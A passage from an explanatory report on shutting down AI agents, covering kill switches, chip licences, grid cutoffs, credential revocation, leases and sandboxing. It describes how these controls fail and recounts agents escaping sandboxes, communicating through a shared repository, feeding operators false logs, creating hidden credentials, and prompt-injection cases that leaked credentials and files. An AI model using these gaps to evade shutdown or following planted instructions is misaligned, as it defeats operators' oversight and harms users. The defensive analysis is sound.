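The two sources divide the sites differently. Perez separates the agent's program from the model, because different firms usually operate the servers they run on, and treats processors and electricity as two sites. Feldgoise and colleagues put disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a whole data centre on the same infrastructure level. They also give the network its own level, while Perez does not include it among his six sites. Perez concentrates on how each stop falls short, while Feldgoise and colleagues emphasise that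 a stop at any level can be narrow or broad. On the network, for instance, an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many.

Perez also notes that the six sites don't include the channels agents use to communicate with one another. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they were meant to read but not modify. Closing such a channel would leave every agent running but make it harder for them to work together.

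### Stopping the model does not cancel the order

Suppose the agent that emailed the supplier now has to order 400 replacement pumps. The model outputs the request, and the orchestrator sends it to the supplier's ordering system with the company's credential. One second later, the model provider shuts down the inference server.

Shutting down the inference server does not cancel an order for pumps that the agent has already placed. The ordering system has received a valid request from a valid account and can process it without the server. It sends a confirmation to the orchestrator, which calls the model for the next step and gets an error. Depending on its settings, the orchestrator may stop, retry until the server comes back, or continue the task with another provider's model. To cancel the order, someone has to contact the supplier before the pumps ship.

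Stopping the orchestrator instead would prevent the retries, but it would not recall the order either. Other programs could still call the model, and a person or an automatic process could restart the agent's program on another server. If only the ordering tool were removed, the agent could still look for another way to order, such as the supplier's website.

Stopping an agent at a point further from its own software tends to affect more than the intended target. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could cut access quickly, but it had no record that would let it sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

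Network stops have the opposite weakness, because they can miss the agent altogether. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers what it would take to cut a data centre off from the internet against its operator's wishes. The authorities would have to reach many private companies, including the carriers and the exchanges where networks meet, and a single missed path could leave the agent connected. Revoking credentials can also fail if the agent has created accounts that no human knows about.

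A cloud provider can act more broadly by suspending an account, restricting the customer's supply of AI chips or refusing to deploy a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies these as administrative controls already in use. They are limited mainly by jurisdiction, because a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules. A cloud provider also cannot use them against a company that runs agents on its own machines.

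### Matching the stop to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive stop, or combination of stops, that will end the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or restrict access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its sandbox without the deployer's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and coordination between those who control them. Whoever orders a stop must know where the incident originates, who controls the stop, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

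The origin of an intrusion can be hard to establish. OpenAI did not trace the July intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Until then, Hugging Face could defend itself, but it could not have told anyone which inference servers to switch off.

OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios also reports that AI companies are layering defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need, because a strong AI system runs across many machines and has no single plug. Within a company, automation would remove the delay of finding the right person to call, but it would help at other companies' sites only if they had agreed in advance to act on a shutdown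 signal.

### Chips that need permission to run

Most of the stops above rely on software that an intruder or an agent with enough access might be able to change. A control built into the processor would be harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Its main purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, but it would also halt an agent's model running on those chips.

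An off signal might never reach a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. Petrie therefore makes the chip depend on regular permission to keep working, so that it shuts down when permission stops arriving. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, sit throughout the chip. Each one performs a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and each keeps its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, and renewing it takes four steps:

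1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
2. The authorizer uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
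4. Each operation then uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations fail.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with a thousand blocks each renewed twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. With 2¹²⁸ possible values, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no practical difference.)

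The number of blocks is the main protection against tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

The authorizer's private key is a more attractive target, because a thief could use it to license any chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Losing every copy of the keys would be just as serious, because the chips would stop working permanently.

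The design is also slow for an emergency. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. A chip that renewed its licence just before the authorizer cut it off could keep running for days. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described to Hall a faster version in which a chip would need a new message every minute. The stop would then take effect almost immediately, but a fault in the network or the authorizer's servers would halt every chip that depended on them just as quickly. Neither version can stop only one agent, since a chip without a licence stops all its work.

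Petrie's switch is still a proposal. Some of its components exist, including compact circuits for checking signatures, but Ansari describes enforcement embedded in hardware as "largely theoretical". Chipmakers would have to design the switch's blocks into new chips and could not add them to the chips now in data centres.

A similar licensing scheme could be introduced sooner through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could support one within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. This scheme is also a proposal, and a weaker one. Petrie's later paper notes that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure might defeat it.

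### Cutting the power

Every processor needs electricity, so cutting the power to the hardware an agent runs on stops it there. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Even a local cutoff becomes difficult when the people who want the power off do not run the building.

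Colgan and colleagues examine that case for the United States. They place disconnection from the grid last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are detection, voluntary disconnection from the network or revocation of credentials, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, and compelled disconnection from the network.

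The paper argues that authorities would most want the last of these options in a middle-range scenario, when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In the paper's example of the middle-range scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The original developer cannot shut the agent down because its contract gives it no control over the modified agent or its hardware.

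Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If the private firms involved do not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues consider the grid "at best a weak backstop". They identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. A running model is harder to locate than one in training because it needs far less computing power, so it can run at smaller, more numerous and less visible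 sites.

The main legal problem with cutting the power is delay. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

Backup power could defeat the order even if the order arrived in time. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after their grid connection was severed. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centres in Loudoun County used backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025. The county is in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

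When a power line failed near Washington in July 2026, data centres switched to backup power and about 3.1 gigawatts of demand disappeared from the grid in roughly 30 seconds, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*. The regional grid was left with a surplus that peaked at 3.49 gigawatts, and it took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but nobody lost power. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) uses the event to argue for stricter reliability rules.

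A forced disconnection of many data centres at once could therefore disturb the grid without stopping the computers. US emergency planning relies on data centres continuing to run on backup power. During a severe cold spell in January 2026, the energy secretary authorized PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to direct data centres and factories to switch to backup generators to free electricity for households and hospitals (Bloomberg, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). A few days earlier, the government had estimated that data centres and other facilities across the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity (Bloomberg, *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm*, 2026).

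The data centre's operator is much better placed than the utility to cut an agent's power. Its staff can switch off particular racks downstream of both the grid supply and the generators, without cutting off other tenants. This fourth rung on the ladder fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Perez also warns that cutting power may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what happened, so the operator should already have copies on another system.

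The case for a grid shutdown assumes an agent capable enough to defeat the earlier rungs but not capable enough to move to other machines before the power goes off. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can do this faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A grid shutdown could still help when the agent depends on scarce hardware or has no access to its own weights.

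### Copies that the owner cannot reach

All of these stops work only on copies and machines controlled by whoever orders them. A model provider can shut down its own inference servers, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the same model on other machines. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The firm in the Brown scenario had obtained its copy lawfully, and the developer still could not stop it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and derivatives under their control.

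Chip licences would extend that reach if they were built. A locked chip needs permission to run any weights, so an authorizer could eventually halt a stolen copy without finding the building it was in. But the authorizer would have to identify the chips or withhold licences from a whole batch, including chips used by legitimate users. The thief could also avoid the licensing requirement by using chips made before it existed or chips from a manufacturer that never adopted it.

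When nobody can switch off a copy of an agent, only the services it tries to use can still block it. A bank can close the account the agent pays from, and a website can block its address or reject its credentials, as long as they recognise the activity as harmful. Neither needs to know where the weights are. However, each protects only its own systems, so the agent can try another bank or website.

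## How does an orchestrator pause or kill an agent, and how fast?

An operator who controls the orchestrator, the credentials and the agent's machine doesn't have to wait for a bank or a website to block the agent. But ending the agent's program is only part of the job, because credentials, child agents and scheduled jobs can all outlast it. An enforced kill takes six steps:

1. The orchestrator refuses to start new sessions for the agent. Otherwise a timer, a retry rule or a waiting message could start a fresh copy while the operator is ending the old one.
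2. The orchestrator stops passing the model's requests to tools. The model may keep producing output, but nothing carries it out.
3. The services that issued the agent's credentials revoke them. This also blocks child agents that act without going through the orchestrator.
4. The operating system ends the agent's process (its running program) from outside.
5. The operator finds and ends child agents, queued work and scheduled jobs.
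6. Something other than the agent confirms that activity has ceased.

Blocking new sessions and tool calls is easy to reverse, so an operator can do both on suspicion alone and decide on further steps afterwards.

A simple way to block tool calls is to have the agent's loop check a flag before every action. Hemingway (2026) gives sample code for this in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*. Hemingway recommends failing closed, which means blocking actions when the check fails, but the sample code lets the agent run if the flag is missing. The code also stores the flag in an environment variable, which a program copies when it starts, so changing it later would not stop an agent that is already running. Hemingway recommends a shared database for real use, which solves this problem, but the flag still cannot interrupt an action already under way.

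Revoking an agent's credentials is different from deleting its identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each identity one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that revocation does not erase the audit records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, warns that a compromised agent that has lost its session may keep its registration and trust relationships, which it could use to regain access. It therefore makes sense to suspend the identity during the incident. The operator can remove it permanently after deciding that the agent will not return.

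### Ending or freezing the process

On Linux, the operating system of most servers, one program can stop another by sending it a signal. Linux man-pages' *signal(7)* explains that a program can catch the ordinary termination signal, SIGTERM, and run its own code in response, or ignore the signal. Catching it gives the program a chance to save its work, but whether it stops then depends on the agent's software. A program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which ends it, or SIGSTOP, which suspends it. A program that ignores SIGTERM also passes that setting on to the programs it starts, so SIGTERM may fail to stop them too.

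An agent with a command line can start many programs, and killing one leaves the others running. Linux can keep a program and everything it starts in a *control group*. When an operator writes "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and its subgroups, according to kernel documentation by Brauner. It also handles processes that start during the kill.

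Control groups also have a freezer, which suspends a whole group without the programs in it detecting the pause. By contrast, other programs can detect SIGSTOP and the signal that resumes a process, and may react badly. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer*, suspending and resuming a command shell this way makes both it and its parent shell exit. Gushchin (2019), in *cgroup*, documents two flags that show an operator whether the group is frozen and whether it still contains live processes. A proposed addition to the kernel manual, *Documentation/cgroup-v2*, warns that anyone who can write to the freeze file can stop everything in the group, whatever their other rights, so the agent should have no access to it.

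Many developers instead rely on their agent framework's cancel function, which is weaker. Khan found that in all six frameworks tested, a tool's action could still take effect after the run had reported being cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread. Three frameworks could also report a timeout before the action completed, while CrewAI waited past the deadline for the action to finish and only then reported the timeout. OpenAI's Agents SDK did not allow its own time limit to be set on a tool it could not interrupt, which at least stops developers from relying on a limit that doesn't work.

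Killing the process from outside also ends its threads, but it does not cancel a request that has already left the machine, such as an order for 400 pumps.

### What the process leaves behind

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can carry an agent's authority past the end of its process, including child processes, delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations and webhooks (addresses that other services call when something happens). In one example, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then receives confirmation that the agent was cancelled, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three observations are correct, but a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

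Zhu and Wang's remedy combines a *cut* with a *fence*. The cut retires the agent's permission in a central record, so nobody can issue new authority under it. The fence makes each service that could carry out an action reject anything that relies on the retired permission. They tested these with an action scheduled before the stop and due after it. The action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and one that used only the cut. It failed in two runs that used both the cut and the fence, and again when they restarted the system or let an outdated process attempt it. This small test shows how the logic works but doesn't measure how often real systems fail. The fence also needs support from every service involved, and an outside supplier may not offer it.

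Stopping a child agent is harder when it also works for someone else. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking delegated authority, withdraws only the link between two agents, so a child with another valid authorization stays active. Zhu and Wang add that the child must formally switch to the other authorization before continuing. Otherwise it could use that authorization to finish the stopped agent's work. In an emergency, an operator who can't tell whose work a shared child is doing would do better to freeze it and sort out the authorizations later.

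### Confirming that activity has ceased

A message that says "revoked" may describe any of several stages. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, distinguish six:

- The issuer records the revocation.
- The sender queues it.
- The network acknowledges delivery.
- A receiver stores it.
- Every gateway enforces it.
- No forbidden action takes effect during a set observation period.

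Liu and colleagues tested the gap between storing a revocation and enforcing it on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Its four gateways, which never received the revocations, allowed all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225, and every one took effect. The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two separate deployments. The share of about half reflects how the experiment divided the calls, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice.

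Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways denied all of them. When the revocation reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 further calls, which changed files or database records 145 times. An operator therefore has to check where the effects would appear, such as the mail server, the ordering system or the database.

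Silence from the agent is weaker evidence that it has stopped. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), agents send regular signals called *heartbeats*, and a server marks an agent unreachable if none arrive for 2.5 times the agent's declared interval. The protocol therefore doesn't rely on an agent to report its own failure, but an agent that has lost its connection to the status server may still be able to place orders. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: quiet, not quiet and indeterminate. If evidence is missing, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the operator waits.

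### Why a pause needs more than a freeze

A frozen agent keeps its memory, but its surroundings can change while it is paused. A mail server may close the idle connection. A database may keep a record locked because the agent never finished with it, which blocks other programs that need it. Credentials may expire, or a colleague may email the supplier. When the agent resumes, it acts on what it knew before the pause, which may be out of date.

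To pause an agent carefully, the orchestrator first blocks new tool calls and lets the current one finish or fail. It then releases locks, closes connections and saves a checkpoint before freezing the process. To resume, it obtains fresh credentials, reconnects and updates the agent's information before allowing any tool calls. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, enforces some of these resumption checks after a crash. If a restarted agent presents an expired permission or refers to an outdated state, the coordinating agent rejects its command, and the restarted agent must resynchronize and request new authorization. The same rule would suit a pause because it forces a new decision about whether the agent may continue.

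Resuming an agent can also repeat work. LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so an email sent earlier in the same step goes out twice. Three other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

An operator who decides not to resume a frozen agent must still terminate its process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how this works in NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program that runs agents in sandboxes. Deleting a sandbox cuts off the program that supervises it, so the frozen agent cannot resume. Restarting a sandbox issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

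### Stop categories from industrial machines

IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machines, defines three stop categories that cover these choices. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms, and they apply fairly well to agents.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removes power immediately | Blocks tool calls, revokes credentials and kills the process at once |
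| 1 | Brings the machine to rest under control, then removes power | Allows a short fixed time to finish or undo the current operation, then does the same |
| 2 | Brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on | Lets the current operation finish, then freezes the agent with its state and credentials intact |

A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators, the parts that move, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. For an agent, the equivalent of an actuator is a tool or a credential. The model can keep running on its inference server during a category 0 stop, just as a robot's controller can stay on while its motors have no power.

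The standard also requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and to override every other function. By that rule, pausing an agent but leaving its credentials valid would not count as an emergency stop. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, another manufacturer's guide, adds that a stop must take priority over a start and that resetting it must not create a hazard. An orchestrator that automatically restarts crashed agents could let a start override a stop, and one that releases a backlog of held tool calls as soon as someone clears the stop could make the reset hazardous.

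The analogy fails for work the agent has already handed to other systems, such as the pump order, because no category of stop halts that work.

TechTarget's current guidance for businesses covers the two ends of this scale. A "hard stop" closes connections and revokes keys, while a "session quarantine" suspends one task without crashing the agent. A Category 1 stop lies between them and is the better default for ordinary faults such as an exceeded budget.

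### Six ways to interrupt a single action

Stop categories apply to a whole agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes finer control. A policy engine, which forms the "reasoning plane", examines the agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, and can choose among six interruptions at each point. It sends its decisions to the network, identity, endpoint (the machine or runtime where the action executes) and data planes, which carry them out. Tallam does not sort the interruptions by whether they depend on the model, but this can be judged from their definitions.

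| Interruption | What it does | Does it work without the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent until a condition is true or a time limit passes | Yes, if it holds every action in progress and has no time limit |
| Escalate | Holds the agent until a person, a more authorized agent or an outside process decides | The hold does; the decision may rest with another model |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Yes, once services stop accepting the broader credentials |
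| Modify | Rewrites a plan, a tool's arguments, a search or a response | Yes for a tool's arguments; a model may depart from a rewritten plan |
| Defer | Waits for a condition until a deadline, then decides again | Yes, if the agent cannot influence the condition |
| Rollback | Restores a checkpoint and runs compensating actions | Restoring does; compensation depends on outside services |

The time limit on a pause is a weakness because, in Tallam's definition, the agent resumes when the limit passes, even if the condition for resuming is still false. For a safety stop, reaching the limit should lead to a refusal or a further hold. A pause can also let parallel actions through, as the approval gates in Khan's tests did.

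None of the six interruptions kills an agent. Tallam treats an ordinary denial as an indefinite pause at the moment of action. The denial blocks that action but leaves the process, its timers and its children in place, so an operator would still have to run the rest of the kill sequence.

The architecture fails closed by default, but operators may let some planes enforce decisions after an action has begun and trigger a rollback if enforcement fails. In those cases, the control repairs the action's effects rather than preventing them. Tallam measured the policy engine's decisions at under ten microseconds but did not test the full system with a live agent, so that figure excludes the time needed to deliver and enforce a decision.

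### Kill commands and leases

A kill command has to reach the systems that will carry it out. TechTarget recommends sending such commands through instant messaging software, because waiting for each agent to check for them can be considerably slower. If a network split cuts an agent's machine off from the control plane, the command will not arrive, and the agent can keep working with anything on its own side of the split.

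With a *lease*, an agent's permission expires unless something renews it. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across clouds and devices, tested five-second leases. Entries that Nexus renewed every two seconds stayed available. Entries it stopped renewing disappeared between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. The test measured only whether entries were available and did not try to stop a working agent.

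Leases, like chip licences, also halt healthy agents when the network splits. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for supercomputers, limits the lasting damage. Several coordinators must agree to renew a machine's lease. If too few of them can communicate, they renew no leases, but machines keep their membership and don't have to rejoin from scratch. Each machine counts its lease from the moment it sent the renewal request and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops acting before any coordinator treats the lease as expired.

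A lease that the agent's own machine enforces fails if the agent controls that machine. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives the check to the services that child agents use. A parent agent regularly signs a short message, also called a heartbeat, and a child must present a recent one with every request. The service checks the signature and the age of the message with a stored public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact anyone. After the parent stops signing, a child can act for at most

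*W*max + Δ*h* + ε,

where *W*max is the oldest heartbeat the service accepts, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest error between the clocks. With values of 30, 10 and 1 seconds, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake compared heartbeats with ordinary access tokens by killing a parent agent while five child agents were working. With ordinary tokens, the children made 175 more tool calls during the 44.7-second trial, and the tokens would have stayed valid for nearly another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another trial, Deochake instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying after the revocation, and all ten attempts failed.

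The limit depends on how closely the clocks agree. When the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the measured delay rose from 40 seconds to 70. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest level lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the calculated limit of 8. Lost heartbeats can also make services refuse legitimate requests. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten was lost, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the cutoff was 10 seconds.

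A larger concern is that the parent is itself an agent. If it misbehaves and the operator cannot kill it, it can keep signing heartbeats for all its children. The design is much safer if the orchestrator or another program outside the model's control signs them instead. Operators can also send a kill command for speed and rely on the lease for any machine the command does not reach.

### How long until the agent is silent?

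The worst-case time from the start of a problem to the end of all activity is a sum:

time to silence = detection + propagation + remaining credential life + longest action in flight.

A hypothetical company's purchasing agent has started to place duplicate orders through a child agent on another machine. Monitoring takes 60 seconds to detect the problem. The stop command takes another 5 seconds to reach the services involved, but it cannot end the child's process, and those services accept any unexpired credential. The child has just renewed its credential when the command arrives, so it has 300 seconds left. Its slowest action takes 30 seconds and may begin just before the credential expires, so the last action could finish 395 seconds after the duplicate orders began.

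If the services check at every call whether the credential is still valid, the total falls from 395 seconds to 95. The child starts two new actions a second until its permission ends, so it starts 730 actions without these checks and 130 with them. It starts none in the last 30 seconds, when it is only finishing old ones.

| | Credential lasts 300 s | Credential lasts 30 s | Checked at every call |
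|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Propagation | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Remaining credential life | 300 s | 30 s | 0 s |
| Longest action in flight | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Time to silence | 395 s | 125 s | 95 s |
| New actions started | 730 | 190 | 130 |

*Hypothetical figures for one agent that starts two actions a second.*

The last column assumes that every gateway has received the revocation. A gateway cut off like those in Liu and colleagues' study would keep accepting the old credential until it expired, which brings the worst case back to 395 seconds. Short-lived credentials are therefore useful even when services check every call. Ordinary access tokens last much longer than the one in the example, typically 15 to 60 minutes according to Deochake. With a one-hour token, the worst case would be 3,695 seconds.

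Shorter leases require more renewal requests. 10,000 agents make about 33 requests a second if each renews every 300 seconds, and about 333 if each renews every 30 seconds. Real systems need more, because an agent that renews only at the last moment will lose its lease if one message is lost. Nexus renewed its five-second leases every two seconds. At the same ratio, a 30-second lease needs renewal every 12 seconds, or about 833 requests a second for 10,000 agents. Checking every call would mean 20,000 checks a second if all the agents worked at the pace in the example, although many gateways could share that load. Deochake's heartbeats avoid individual renewal requests, because a parent signs one 168-byte message per interval and sends it to all its children.

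Once services check every call, detection accounts for 60 of the remaining 95 seconds, so better monitoring would save more time than a faster kill command. Detection can also take far longer than a minute. Hemingway retells an account of four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days while every health check showed them working normally. Nobody noticed until the $47,000 bill arrived. An automatic spending limit could have stopped them much earlier without anyone noticing the loop.

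## How does a sandbox keep actions contained and reversible?

Even with a check at every call, the purchasing agent in the last example started 130 actions before the stop took effect. A sandbox limits what such actions can reach. It can also preserve the original files, so the operator can discard the agent's changes.

### From an ordinary process to a small virtual machine

A program reads files, starts other programs and uses the network by making *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's programs can reach.

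An ordinary process has all the permissions of the user who started it, including access to their saved passwords, but the operating system can restrict it further. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this approach for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. At first the product asked for approval before most actions, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside its workspace and blocks the network by default, which cut the requests by 84%. A program outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive instruction or a careless approval can let a command run outside it.

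A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and the network. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' work, runs each agent in a container that also limits its resources and filters its system calls. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. gVisor, a more heavily protected type of container, puts a layer between the programs and the kernel that handles most system calls itself and makes only a narrow set of requests to the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, isolates programs further by running its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the rest of the physical machine.

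| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an escape would take |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files, network and the user's permissions | Nothing, since it already has the user's access |
| Container | Kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel, or a careless setting |
| Container with its own system-call layer | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in the layer, and usually another in the host's kernel |
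| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and physical hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware |

Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

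Any service that every sandbox can reach weakens all of them, however well each is otherwise isolated. It gives agents a way to affect one another, and if it has internet access, it may give them a way out, as it did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls that arrangement a classic failure of segregation. An operator can give each sandbox its own copy of the service. If that is impractical, the shared service needs as much protection as the sandboxes.

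### Keeping credentials outside and limiting traffic

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained a buried instruction to send the colleague's saved cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model had little reason to find it suspicious. If the credentials had been out of the agent's reach, it could not have sent them even when it tried to follow the instruction.

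Like Kodathala's credential broker, a sandbox can let an agent use an account without holding its credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy, a program on the host that intercepts requests leaving the sandbox. The sandbox contains only a placeholder credential, and if a request matches a service on the proxy's list, the proxy inserts the real one before forwarding the request.

A simpler remedy would be to give the sandbox a credential with very narrow permissions. Anthropic considers this insufficient because it assumes limits on what Claude can do with such a credential, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The company instead keeps the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy handles the calls. This prevents the agent from stealing the credentials, but the agent can still misuse them through any request that the proxy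 accepts.

Operators therefore also limit where requests can go, usually by blocking all outgoing traffic except to an approved list of addresses. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions planted in a file could make Claude upload the user's files to a stranger's account at that same service. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because each entry allows everything the agent can do at that address. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine.

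The filter Anthropic had written itself failed, but gVisor and the hypervisors did not. Other operators will probably find the same pattern, because thousands of people have attacked and repaired the standard components, and nobody has done that for a company's own proxy.

### Layers that leave the original untouched

*Copy-on-write* storage starts with a read-only base and an empty writable layer on top. When a program in the sandbox changes a file, the system copies the file, or just the affected part of it, into the writable layer and changes the copy. Programs in the sandbox then read the changed copy, and the original stays intact. Deleting the writable layer discards every change, so nobody has to work out what the agent changed.

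The same method makes it easy to save a series of earlier states. The system saves a state by freezing the current layer and putting a new empty one above it, and returns to that state by dropping the layers added since. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that can switch layers in 0.19 milliseconds while the agent's programs keep their files open. The average step in their coding sessions changed about 0.005% of the stored files and 12.2% of the agent's working memory, so the sandbox has little to copy.

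An agent's state includes the files in its sandbox and the programs running in memory, such as a test database or web server that a coding agent has started. A full *snapshot* saves both. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, takes full snapshots by default, and one snapshot can start many identical sandboxes. It also offers a lighter, files-only snapshot, but a sandbox restored from one has to reboot and loses its running programs.

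In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing memory matters. They replayed recorded agent sessions, crashed each one once at a random point and restored it in different ways. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 8% to 13% of tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28% to 42%. On the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because only the final code counts. The Crab system, which also saves running programs when they have changed, recovered correctly in every task on both benchmarks. A recording cannot adapt to a damaged environment, so they also ran a smaller test with a live model on 50 command-line tasks. The model solved 28% with only the conversation restored and 34% with the files restored too, so its own repairs did not make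 up for the lost memory.

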